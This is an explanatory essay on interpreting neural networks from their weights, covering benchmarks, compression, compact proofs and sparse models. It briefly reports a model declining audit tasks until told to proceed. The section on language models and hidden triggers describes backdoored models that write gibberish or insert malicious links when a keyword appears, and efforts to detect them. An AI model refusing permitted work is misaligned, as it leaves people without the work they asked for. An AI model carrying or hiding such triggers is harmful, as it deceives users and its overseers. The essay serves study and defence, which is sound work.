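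Liu and Yang also tested a more realistic fault. They trained a network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. Astra at first declined most such tasks because the prompt didn't say what to compare each group with, but it stopped declining when told to make a sensible choice and continue. With the calculator, it then found the affected group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. An ordinary search program found nearly the same group, women farmers over 70, in less than a second, but Liu and Yang had designed the search knowing what sort of group to look for.

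Liu and Yang conclude that an outsider could audit such a network without asking the vendor for its weights. They contrast their result with a study by Nusrat and Nusrat, in which an investigator with only a few queries and no tools did worse than one that read the weights. Their explanation is that an investigator's performance depends on its budget for computation and queries, not on whether it can see the weights.

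This explanation fits their networks, but their scoring could not have revealed an important advantage of the weights, which is that they can show how a network computes its outputs. It tested only whether the surrogate described how the outputs depend on the inputs. The two toy networks would get identical scores on such a test, even though they work differently. Liu and Yang therefore showed only that the weights added nothing to an account of what these networks compute.

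Repairing the network was the only task that required the weights, and it was the task Astra did worst. With the calculator, Astra corrected most of the bias against the women farmers but changed other patients' predictions more than the instructions allowed. A short program did slightly better in 0.2 seconds.

### A cycle too long to watch

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) presents *WEBench*, a benchmark on which Astra solved 1,218 of 1,461 problems. Astra could write programs to analyse the weights and run each network up to 50 times, but it could not train anything. It solved all 448 problems in which the weights alone determined the answer, and 256 of the 271 in which the task supplied a statistical assumption, for example that the inputs follow a bell curve. It solved 514 of the 742 (69%) in which the answer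 depended on how the network behaves on real data that Astra never saw. These results seem at first to contradict Liu and Yang, because Astra did best on the problems that required only the weights.

The results are compatible because they concern different questions. A few queries are enough to determine whether two laboratory values interact. WEBench includes questions that can be answered by reading the weights but not by any feasible number of runs.

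The clearest example is a *recurrent* network, which runs step by step, with its units receiving their own previous activations. It has 23 units and four outputs, and receives no external input after it starts. Each output eventually repeats, and the task is to determine after exactly how many steps. The network contains counters that wrap around like the hands of a clock, and detectors that fire when several counters reach given positions at the same step.

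In a smaller case, one counter signals every 4 steps, at steps 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on, and another signals every 6 steps, at steps 3, 9, 15, 21 and so on. Their signals coincide every 12 steps, at steps 9, 21, 33 and so on, because 12 is the smallest number that both 4 and 6 divide. If the second counter starts one step earlier, it signals at steps 2, 8, 14, 20 and so on, which are all even. The first counter signals only at odd steps, so the signals never coincide. Reading the counters makes it possible to prove this, whereas watching their outputs shows only that the signals have not coincided so far.

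Astra rescaled the units until every weight was a whole number, which made the counters visible. In one network, two counters had periods of 152 and 428. These numbers share a factor of 4, so the counters coincide every 152 × 428/4 = 16,264 steps. This event drives a chain of four more counters, which pass on one signal for every 488, 234, 66 and 220 signals they receive. The last output therefore repeats after

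16,264 × 488 × 234 × 66 × 220 = 26,966,815,349,760 steps.

A permitted run shows 1,024 steps. Watching a single cycle of nearly 27 trillion steps would take about ten months, even at a million steps per second. Astra solved all 20 problems of this kind without running any of the networks.

In another set of problems, the task is to find the largest output a network can produce when each of its 12 inputs lies between −1 and 1. The builders hid the maximum on a narrow spike. If a spike is a tenth as wide as the allowed range in each of 12 directions, it fills only a trillionth of the space, so random inputs will almost never land on it. Astra traced each unit back to the inputs, removed the units that can never switch on, and found the maximum and proved it, again in all 20 problems. A developer who wants to know the worst thing a network can do has a similar question, whereas the mechanistic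 estimates ARC studies concern averages.

WEBench did not include an investigator limited to outputs, so the advantage of reading the weights is inferred from the arithmetic rather than measured. The perfect score is also partly due to the choice of networks. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani used a program to write many of them, so these networks had a tidy design to discover, even though some of their units had been shuffled and rescaled. Astra failed on none of these. All but two of its 243 failures involved trained weights. In the other two, the task was to write a classifier from scratch, so Astra had no weights to read.

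A test by Goworek and colleagues shows how much a tidy design helps. Astra had written a network that plays Breakout, using only 815 of the 20,486 available weights. The researchers asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, to each translate the network, without running it, into an ordinary program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. The models had recovered the network's short list of rules, such as moving the paddle to where the ball will land. A network trained on the same game uses nearly all of its weights, and nobody planned what each unit should do.

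### When the answer depends on the world

A network's weights may not contain the meaning of its inputs and outputs. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers (about 125,000 weights each) but no tools. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known dataset of small photographs in ten classes. By convention, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles and the other six for animals. Opus recognised the dataset and found these two groups in the last layer of weights.

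Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus still found that these four belong together, but named them as if the classes were in their usual order. It labelled the car and truck outputs as deer and horses, and misinterpreted all nine pairs of classes that it tried to interpret. Another network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Opus found that one of its outputs responded to a dark green feature and concluded that the output meant "frog", but it meant trees.

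Ahmed calls this "local arithmetic plus priors": Opus calculated simple facts from the weights and filled in the rest from what it had learned about famous datasets. Most of the tests were run only once, and a model with a calculator might have traced the networks' computations further. But calculation couldn't recover the names of the outputs, because the weights don't contain them. Running the network once on a labelled photograph of a truck would show which output stands for trucks.

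Opus's arithmetic was often impressive, and it let Opus find things that it could not have found from the outputs. Many networks have *normalisation layers*, which rescale signals during training and store a running average of each signal's variance. In the networks that Ahmed used, this average starts at 1, and each training update keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the latest variance. If a signal hardly varies, its stored value after three updates is about 0.9³ = 0.729. Opus found values near 0.729 in networks that Ahmed had stopped after three updates, and correctly inferred how long they had trained.

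Stored statistics can even make up for missing data. In one WEBench task, every photograph is missing some of its colour values, and Astra must adapt a classifier to them without seeing any. Suppose the layer's stored statistics give a variance of 4 for red, 9 for green, and 19 for their sum. The variance of a sum is the two variances plus twice the covariance, so 4 + 9 + 2c = 19, and the covariance c is 3. If green is missing, its best linear estimate therefore rises by 3/4 for each unit of red. In the real task, each small block of pixels has 12 colour values, so there are 78 unknown variances and covariances, which can be calculated from the 96 variances the network stores. Astra wrote the resulting estimates into the first layer and solved 49 of 50 problems.

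Astra failed when it made a wrong assumption about the photographs and didn't test it. In one task, it had to merge pairs of similar dog or cat breeds into single classes by changing the last layer of a classifier. That layer scores each breed by taking a weighted sum of the photograph's features. Suppose there are two features, with weights 3 and 0 for breed A, 0 and 3 for breed B, and 2 and 2 for an unrelated breed C. A photograph of breed A has features 2 and 0, so A scores 6, B scores 0 and C scores 4. Astra averaged the weights of the two breeds it was merging, or came close to it. In this example, averaging A and B gives weights of 1.5 and 1.5, so the merged class scores 3 and loses to C. Averaging fails because each photograph shows one of the two breeds, not a blend. Taking the larger of each pair of weights gives 3 and 3, so the merged class scores 6 and beats C.

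Astra submitted averages or something close to them for ten networks without running any, and all ten submissions failed. Taking the larger weight works for eight of the ten. Astra found this rule on its own when Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani added the hint that the features are never negative. Across all problems that depended on unseen data, Astra failed 41% of those where it never ran the network and 20% of those where it did. The tasks differed, so this does not prove that running the networks caused the lower failure rate.

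Some of these failures result from the investigator's limitations rather than a lack of information. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani took 15 problems with unseen photographs, chosen from the ones on which Astra had done worst, and gave them to other models. Astra had solved 1 of the 15, and its successor, Astra 6.2, solved 14. Choosing problems on which the older model did worst exaggerates the improvement, but the successes show that the weights and a few runs contained enough information.

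Reading a network accurately also doesn't show whether what it learned is true of the world. Liu and Yang trained three networks on different samples of the same simulated patients, and all three learned an interaction between laboratory values that was absent from the rule that generated the data. An investigator who found this interaction in the networks would be wrong to conclude that it held in the patients. Checking whether it did would require further data on patients.

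### Language models and hidden triggers

Liu and Yang's largest network has 38,401 weights, and the trained networks in WEBench have at most about 400,000. Language models are much larger, and the evidence about reading their weights is less encouraging. Liu and Yang describe one specialised system, *Weight Oracles*, which trains a language model with 3 billion weights to read other models' weights and diagnose faults such as hidden triggers. The models it reads are smaller than Liu and Yang's largest network, though more complicated in design.

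*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests AI models on 42 tasks involving networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights, with scores from 0 to 1. On the tasks that only required reading weights, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.93 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74. On tasks that required repairing a network, they averaged 0.57 and 0.40, and no model came close to the repairs that training can make to a language model. In another set of tasks, models had to judge whether a network lacks a skill or has it but cannot use it because of a fault that an edit could remove. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. The scores may be somewhat low, because any run that the automatic checks flagged as breaking the rules received a zero.

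A hidden trigger is a good test of what the weights add, because the weights determine what the trigger is, but running the network is unlikely to reveal it. Goworek and colleagues trained language models with 190 million weights to write gibberish whenever the text contains "<SUDO>". There are about 735 billion strings of six ordinary keyboard characters, so trying strings at random would have little chance of finding the trigger.

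Astra was given the weights of a normal model and a sabotaged one as text and could not run any code. When the sabotage was part of training from the start, Astra picked the right model in all 10 attempts. When the sabotage came from a little extra training at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10, which could easily be luck. It never found the trigger or worked out what the trigger did. In the first case, it noticed unusual weights for some rare tokens, which probably came from the gibberish and not from the trigger.

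In another test, they trained *adapters*, small sets of changes to a model's weights, for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra had to choose between a harmless adapter and one that, when a keyword appeared, made the model insert malicious links or refuse to help. It was right in 30 of 64 attempts, about what guessing would give, and it never identified the keyword or its effect. Liu and Yang's results suggest that a calculator might help a lot, but their networks had only 20 inputs and no hidden keyword.

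## How short an explanation can be, and what it then gets wrong

A complete record of a network's run is accurate but far too long for a person to understand, while a one-sentence summary may be wrong about many inputs. So even people with full access to a network may have to choose between a short explanation and an accurate one.

The *description length* of an explanation is the number of bits needed to write it down, where one bit records one yes-or-no choice. Its *faithfulness* is how closely it matches what the network does, by a stated measure of error, such as the share of inputs for which it predicts the wrong output. If we plot the smallest error achievable by any explanation up to a given length against that length, the curve can fall or stay level but never rise, because a higher limit still allows all the shorter explanations. As at the edge of Levins's region of models, an explanation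 already on the curve can become more accurate only by becoming longer. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, look for points on the same curve by fixing the error they will tolerate and searching for the shortest description that stays within it.

### A rule with twelve exceptions

Suppose a network reads ten binary digits and answers 1 or 0. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs. On all but 12 of them, the network answers 1 exactly when the number of ones is odd. We could describe its behaviour in three ways:

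| Description | Length | Inputs it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A table of every answer | 1,024 bits | None |
| The odd-or-even rule | A few dozen bits, in a suitable code | 12 (1.2%) |
| The rule and a list of exceptions | About 120 bits more than the rule | None |

The table needs one bit for each input. The list needs ten bits to name each exception, or 12 × 10 = 120 bits in total. It can leave out the network's answers for these inputs because they are always the opposite of what the rule predicts. The order of the exceptions doesn't matter, so a code that ignores order needs only about 91 bits. Listing only some of the exceptions gives explanations of intermediate length, with one fewer error for every ten bits added.

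Few possible networks have such a short description. There are 2^1,024 ways to assign answers to the inputs, but fewer than 2^924 descriptions shorter than 924 bits. So fewer than one assignment in 2^100 has an exact description more than 100 bits shorter than the table. Allowing 12 errors hardly helps, because it saves at most about 91 bits for nearly all assignments. A short explanation is possible only if the network's behaviour has some regularity.

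Whether an explanation should include the 120-bit list of exceptions depends on what the 12 inputs are. If the network sorts parcels and all inputs are equally common, someone who knows only the rule will mispredict one parcel in 85, which may not matter. If the network controls a lock and the exceptions are codes that open it for anyone, the list is the most important part of the explanation. A hidden trigger in a language model is this kind of exception.

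The figure of 1.2% also assumes that all inputs are equally likely. If the 12 exceptions made up half of the inputs the network receives in use, the rule would be wrong half the time. The weights determine which inputs are exceptions, but not how often they occur or how much harm a mistake does.

### Can a network that knows a lot have a short description?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that the most capable networks probably have no short description. They assume that people, at least so far, need a compact description to understand something. They point out that the world is full of facts that nobody could work out from general principles, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. A network that performs as well as a person on a wide range of tasks must have learned many such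 facts. Any description that works as well as the network must contain them too, so it can't be short.

"What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?" contrasts noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well, and any small set leaves out a lot that would improve a player's game. The paper also reports that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 numbers, and that nobody can interpret the compressed versions either. It recommends studying how networks learn, since the code that trains an image classifier takes fewer than 100 lines.

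They are right about particulars. If a network correctly answers a million yes-or-no questions whose answers are as irregular as coin tosses, a description that yields all the answers needs about a million bits. The evidence from ImageNet is weaker because it shows only that the methods people tried could not compress the networks further.

Go is also a weaker example than it looks, because short descriptions do exist. A program of a few pages could play perfectly by trying every continuation to the end of the game, although it would never finish. Some Go networks learned entirely by playing against themselves, so the training program, the rules of Go and the training seed are a short, exact description of each one. Running that program again with the same seed, hardware and software would reproduce every weight. But neither description helps anyone see how the network chooses a move. These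 networks seem to lack a short description that a person can use without an enormous calculation.

The premise most open to doubt is that an explanation must work as well as the network. A telephone directory may hold a list of a million numbers that nobody can shorten, but one sentence can explain how to find a number, because the names are in alphabetical order. A short account of how a language model stores and retrieves facts could also be accurate without listing them. It might predict what happens when someone disables part of the retrieval mechanism, but not how the model will answer a question about balloons. Lillicrap and Kording accept that such partial accounts can be useful, and that a full understanding of an ImageNet network may be possible. Their argument rules out only a short account from which someone could work out the network's answers on everything it has learned.

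A network also isn't necessarily simple just because the data it learns from follow a simple law. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits that followed Newton's law of gravity. The network predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to give the forces between the bodies, its answers implied different laws of gravity for different parts of the data. So although Newton's law is a short description of the orbits, it doesn't describe how this network predicts them.

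### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

One way to measure how much an explanation captures is to use it in a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small networks to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They then proved lower bounds on each network's accuracy, using proofs of different lengths.

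The longest proof runs the network on all of the roughly 16.8 million (64^4) inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.

A shorter proof uses the fact that these networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. When a number rises by 1, the attention it gets grows about 3.4 times, so the largest number usually dominates. The output weights each of the four numbers' contributions by the attention that number gets. If a network correctly picks 50 from 50, 20, 20, 10 and from 50, 30, 30, 10, as well as from a few similar inputs, it must also pick 50 from 50, 20, 30, 10. So the proof has to check only inputs that contain at most three different numbers. The shortest proofs simplify further and handle at most two numbers at a time.

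| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Consider two numbers at a time | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee gets weaker because a proof has to use the worst case for anything it doesn't calculate. Understanding the network strengthens the guarantee even when the proof's length is fixed. One step in the shortest proof relies on knowing which quantities barely vary, and without that step a proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9%.

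These lengths count the arithmetic needed to check a proof, not the bits needed to write an explanation. The guarantees also concern how well the networks do their task, rather than how well an explanation matches them. But the pattern is similar to the ten-digit network's, where leaving out detail reduces accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can use compact proofs to evaluate explanations found by other methods.

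Assuming the worst case becomes a serious problem in larger networks. Suppose 10,000 small unexplained effects each push an output up or down by 1. If their directions are independent, they typically add up to about √10,000 = 100, but a proof without information about the directions has to allow for 10,000. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in their tiny networks. When they simplified three sets of weights separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. One remedy they suggest is to reason about the typical case, as ARC does in its mechanistic estimates, but this gives up the guarantee.

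Later work has only partly extended the method to language models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct a proof automatically from a list of *features*, patterns of activation that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a kind of word. For a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the proof guaranteed nothing about the whole model, but it gave a meaningful limit on the error within a single layer.

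Much of the error came from several features acting on the same unit at once, so the researchers trained the list so that one feature dominated at each unit. They raised the strongest feature's average share from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations, but raising it to 92% increased the reconstruction error by a quarter.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a different kind of guarantee for image networks. Its algorithms find a small part of the network that provably agrees with the whole network across a continuous range of inputs, not just on tested inputs.

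### Replacing a language model's parts

Nobody can yet prove much about a whole language model, so researchers replace its parts with simpler ones and measure how much of its behaviour stays the same.

Ayonrinde and colleagues show how features shorten a description, using GPT-2, an early language model. At one point in the model, every token produces 768 activations, which take 5,376 bits to record at 7 bits each. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns a list of features and represents each set of activations with only a few of them. One such list for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active for any token. Identifying each active feature takes about 14.6 bits and recording its strength takes 7, so the description takes 65 × 21.6 ≈ 1,405 bits. This is about a quarter of the original length, but it loses 7% of the variation in the activations.

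The calculation leaves out the list itself, because someone transmitting the activations of many tokens has to send the list only once. But for someone trying to understand the model, learning what 25,000 features mean may be most of the work.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic replaced the multilayer perceptrons of a small, 18-layer language model with 10 million features and left its attention layers unchanged. On average, 88 features were active for each token. The most likely next token in this *replacement model* matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test was hard because it included only tokens that the original had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

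*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement between a model with 600 million weights and its replacement, tested on a narrow set of prompts. The models and methods also differ, so the prompts alone may not explain the difference between the two percentages. Neither percentage means much unless the reader knows which inputs the researchers used.

To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the features missed at each layer, so that the output is exactly right for that prompt. They then draw an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs and the added corrections, which they call *error nodes* because nobody has explained them. Lines show how strongly one node affects another. The full graph is too large to read, so they remove the nodes with the least influence on the output. They report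 the results for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

*Completeness* is roughly the share of the influence on the important nodes that comes from features and tokens still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or removed nodes. The first 28 extra nodes raise it by 12 points, while the last 99 raise it by only 4. A small graph can therefore give the main idea, but a full account has to include many minor contributions.

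The missing part can be the most important. Ameisen and colleagues gave another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a request in scrambled capitals and misspellings for password-stealing software. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes for the scrambled text were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. Features learned from ordinary text are likely to fail on unusual inputs like this one, which a safety team would particularly want to understand.

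Sometimes the graph is accurate but leaves out the interesting step. In one prompt, the narrator mentions visiting Aunt Sally, and a later sentence stops at "Aunt". The model correctly continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this answer, but not why the model attended to that word, because the method takes the attention patterns as given.

Even a replacement model that matches the original's output exactly may use a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature in both the corrected replacement and the original, then compared the effects. The effects agreed reasonably well in the next layer but diverged more and more in later layers.

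In a newer feature model, the error also depends on which layers the features are in. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a Qwen model with 8 billion weights and 36 layers. When 360 active features were allowed per token and divided equally among the layers, they did not account for 27.6% of the variation in the outputs of the parts they replaced. In some middle layers the figure was above 40%. When the division was instead set during training, the middle layers got more features and the last ones got fewer. The average error fell only slightly, to 27.1%. It fell in 27 layers and rose in the last nine.

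An older training method used 452 active features and still left 32.2% unexplained, so a longer description can also be worse. The smallest possible error at that length is no higher than the measured error, but the measurement doesn't show how much lower it could be.

### Training a network to be simpler

Developers can train a network that is easier to explain, instead of looking for a short explanation of an existing one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

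They then chose 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of units and connections, that could do each task with the rest of the model's units fixed at their average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or *dense*, model that predicted code equally well. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they wanted by allowing more connections.

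In one task, the model has to end a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The circuit that does this has nine connections. One unit detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second's.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05. From this short explanation, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, before they had seen it do so. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability.

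These explanations require a sparse model, which takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an equally capable dense model. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues got both smaller circuits and better predictions by enlarging the model without adding nonzero weights, but they have had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they think more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

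A readable sparse model also doesn't explain the dense models that people already use. In a preliminary attempt to connect them, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, and a translation between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other kind.

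Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how many single weights have a short description. They asked a language model to write a rule for when a given weight matters, for example only after certain words. They then kept the weight only where the rule applied and set it to zero elsewhere. To pass, the rule had to recover at least three quarters of the performance lost by removing the weight entirely. Keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply also had to recover no more than a quarter of that loss. They rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text.

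A language model wrote rules describing when individual weights matter. On new text, the rules reliably passed for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. In the dense model with the lowest rate, the rules for 12% of the weights had passed on the text used to write them, so nearly all of those rules failed on new text. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no reliable rule, and even a reliable rule doesn't describe what the weight does.

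Dense models might still consist of simple pieces that aren't single weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the 67 million weights of a language model into pieces that add up to the original, so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input. To check that it doesn't need the others, they searched for the most damaging way to remove them, wholly or in part. This test is stricter than removing pieces at random and resembles the worst-case reasoning of compact proofs. Under standard training, their pieces gave a better tradeoff between the number in use and the accuracy of the output than transcoders, the type of replacement Ameisen and colleagues used.

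### Short for which reader?

One objection to all these measurements is that the length of an explanation depends on what its reader already knows. Suppose the ten-digit network's 12 exceptions, read as binary numbers, are the multiples of 89 from 0 to 979. A reader who knows about binary numbers and multiples can replace the list of 120 bits with the phrase "multiples of 89", while one who sees only strings of digits still needs the list.

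A program written in one general-purpose programming language can be run in any other with a translator of fixed length. The shortest descriptions of the same thing in the two languages therefore differ in length by at most the length of a translator. That difference may be negligible next to billions of weights, but a translator can easily be longer than 120 bits. In place of a translator, a human reader may need years of education to understand a short description.

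Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, build the reader into their definition of length. Their *compositional description length* applies to an explanation that divides a network into parts:

total length = length of the wiring + length of all the parts + cost of interpreting the parts

The wiring is the description of how the parts connect. The first two terms depend only on the network and how someone has divided it. The interpretation term depends on how far the parts are from concepts the reader already has.

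Suppose one way of dividing a network into parts takes 900 bits to describe the parts and their wiring, plus 300 bits to explain what the parts mean, for a total of 1,200. A second way takes only 700 bits to describe, but its parts are odd mixtures that need 600 bits of explanation, for a total of 1,300. The second division saves 200 bits of description but needs 300 more bits of interpretation, so it is a worse explanation.

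Suppose two concepts each appear half the time and always together. Recording them separately takes two bits. A single feature for both takes only one bit, but it has two meanings. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) proves more generally that, at a fixed error, a sparse autoencoder's features can come closer to having one meaning each only if the description uses more bits.

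Gauderis and colleagues conjecture that shorter structures will usually be easier to interpret as well, because people often have concepts for the regularities that a network exploits. They don't measure how much effort interpretation takes for any actual reader. Their definition makes clear what depends on the reader but doesn't remove that dependence.

The error, however, need not depend on the reader. Anyone with a copy of the ten-digit network can run it on all 1,024 inputs and find that the odd-or-even rule fails on 12, whether or not they know what a multiple is. For a larger network, they can estimate the error from a sample of inputs. Gauderis and colleagues point out that a network's behaviour has none of the noise in an ecologist's counts, so researchers can set a limit on the error in advance and then look for the simplest explanation within it. They also apply the limit to each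 part the explanation covers, so an explanation can't pass by giving the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

People still have to choose which error to measure, and the choice can change which explanation looks best. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares two simplified versions of Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google. One uses transcoders, while the other keeps some of the model's own units and adds a simple trained correction. The second version matched the original's output probabilities more closely but reconstructed its activations less accurately. It would be the better choice for someone who cares about what the model writes, though the transcoders might suit someone who wants an accurate account of the intermediate steps.

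Researchers may also measure the error of something other than the explanation people read. Ameisen and colleagues measured how well their features reproduced a model's activations, but readers rely on the features' short labels. One feature became active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. From examples of text, the researchers at first thought it represented any sum ending in 5, which would include 7 + 8. Labels don't affect reconstruction error, so measuring that error couldn't reveal the mistake. The researchers could find such mistakes because addition is simple enough to check a feature on every pair of numbers. They expect labels to be much less reliable for features related to refusals, where they can't check every case.

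## Choosing the level at which to describe a network

Someone who has decided how long an explanation may be and how much error to accept still has to choose whether it should describe single weights, hidden units, or something larger. A complete record of the weights doesn't settle this choice, because it lists the numbers without grouping them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles because researchers can read every weight but still have to propose features and test whether the network has them. The obvious parts to describe, neurons and weights, are often poor candidates. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that these often don't correspond to distinct functions.

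### One network at six levels

Here is a network that reads three binary digits, a, b and c, and outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1:

p = max(0, 2a + 2b − c + 1)

q = max(0, 2c − a − b + 2)

u = max(0, p + q − 4)

v = max(0, p + q − 5)

output = u − v

It works because p + q always equals the number of ones plus 3. As the number of ones goes from 0 to 3, u is 0, 0, 1 and 2, while v is 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the output is 0, 0, 1 and 1. These 16 stored numbers completely specify the network, but we can describe it in at least six ways. Each description predicts the results of different interventions.

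| Level | Description | An intervention whose result it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The five equations | Deleting v from the last equation makes the output 2 for 111 |
| Neurons | The values of p, q, u and v for each input, and how they affect one another | Fixing p at 0 makes the output 0 for every input |
| Features | Two quantities, a + b and c, each spread over p and q | Raising p by 2 and lowering q by 1 has the same effect as one more 1 among the first two digits |
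| Circuit | For inputs with at most two ones, p, q and u do all the work | Removing v makes no difference for these inputs |
| Algorithm | Count the ones in the first two digits, add the third digit, and check whether the total is at least 2 | Replacing the count for the first two digits with 2 makes the output 1 |
| Behaviour | The output is 1 when most digits are 1 | Changing a digit of the input, but nothing inside the network |

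The neuron-level description is accurate but unintuitive. The value of p is twice the number of ones among the first two digits, minus the third digit, plus 1. The feature level describes the same activations more simply by combining p and q.

In principle, someone with the equations could work out every result in the table. The higher-level descriptions are shorter, but they leave out what would happen if someone damaged a particular weight. The behaviour level is enough for someone who only wants the output and can list all eight inputs, but with a larger network the algorithm matters for prediction too. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that two networks can fit their training data equally well and still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm training found.

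Ayonrinde and Jaburi use an older, three-level scheme from the vision scientist David Marr. The *computational* level covers what a system computes and why, the *algorithmic* level covers the steps and the representations they use, and the *implementation* level covers the physical machinery. They write that we know essentially everything about a network at the implementation level, so the open questions are about the other two.

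### When is a pattern real?

If the same numbers allow several descriptions, the higher levels may be real or may exist only in the observer's mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for this in *Real Patterns* (1991). He printed six frames of 900 dots, each showing five black bars with some random noise added. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than that, whether or not anyone has found it.

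The bars pass this test even when a quarter of the dots are wrong. An efficient code then needs about 730 bits to record which dots are wrong, plus a few more to describe the bars, which is still fewer than the 900 bits needed to list every dot. When half of the dots are wrong, recording the errors takes all 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing and the pattern is no longer there.

Two people can also be right to choose different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines that Jones and Brown bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern, expects many errors and sets his odds accordingly. Brown has found order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate much more. Brown might call his pattern more real, but Jones can reply that he earns just as much, perhaps more, because his method lets him place more bets. Dennett thinks there may be no fact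 that makes one of them wrong. The better choice depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort the observer can spare.

The choice is still constrained, since a person who bets on a pattern that isn't there will lose money. Observers also face this choice when they have full information. Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three becomes or stays on, and any other cell becomes or stays off. The game is deterministic and nothing in it is hidden, so anyone who applies the rule can predict every cell perfectly.

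Players nevertheless talk about larger objects. A *glider* is a five-cell shape that moves diagonally across the grid, although the cells themselves do not move, and an *eater* is a shape that can destroy a glider in four steps. Someone who knows about these shapes can predict how a collision will end without working through the cells. This is less reliable than applying the rule, because stray debris can break an eater. People have shown that gliders and eaters could form a general-purpose computer on a grid of about 10 trillion cells. If it were running a chess program, an observer who realised this could predict its next move by thinking about chess, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

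A network's owner is in a similar position to the observer of this grid, who has complete access and can predict it perfectly at the lowest level without knowing that it is playing chess. Williams and colleagues criticise the assumption that each network has one true division into parts. They argue that the best division depends on whether researchers want to control outputs, understand how the network handles new inputs, or detect deception. For example, when someone trains sparse autoencoders with longer lists of features, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. The shorter and longer lists may both be useful, much as a doctor can study an organ or its cells, though researchers tend to see the splitting as a failure to find the true features.

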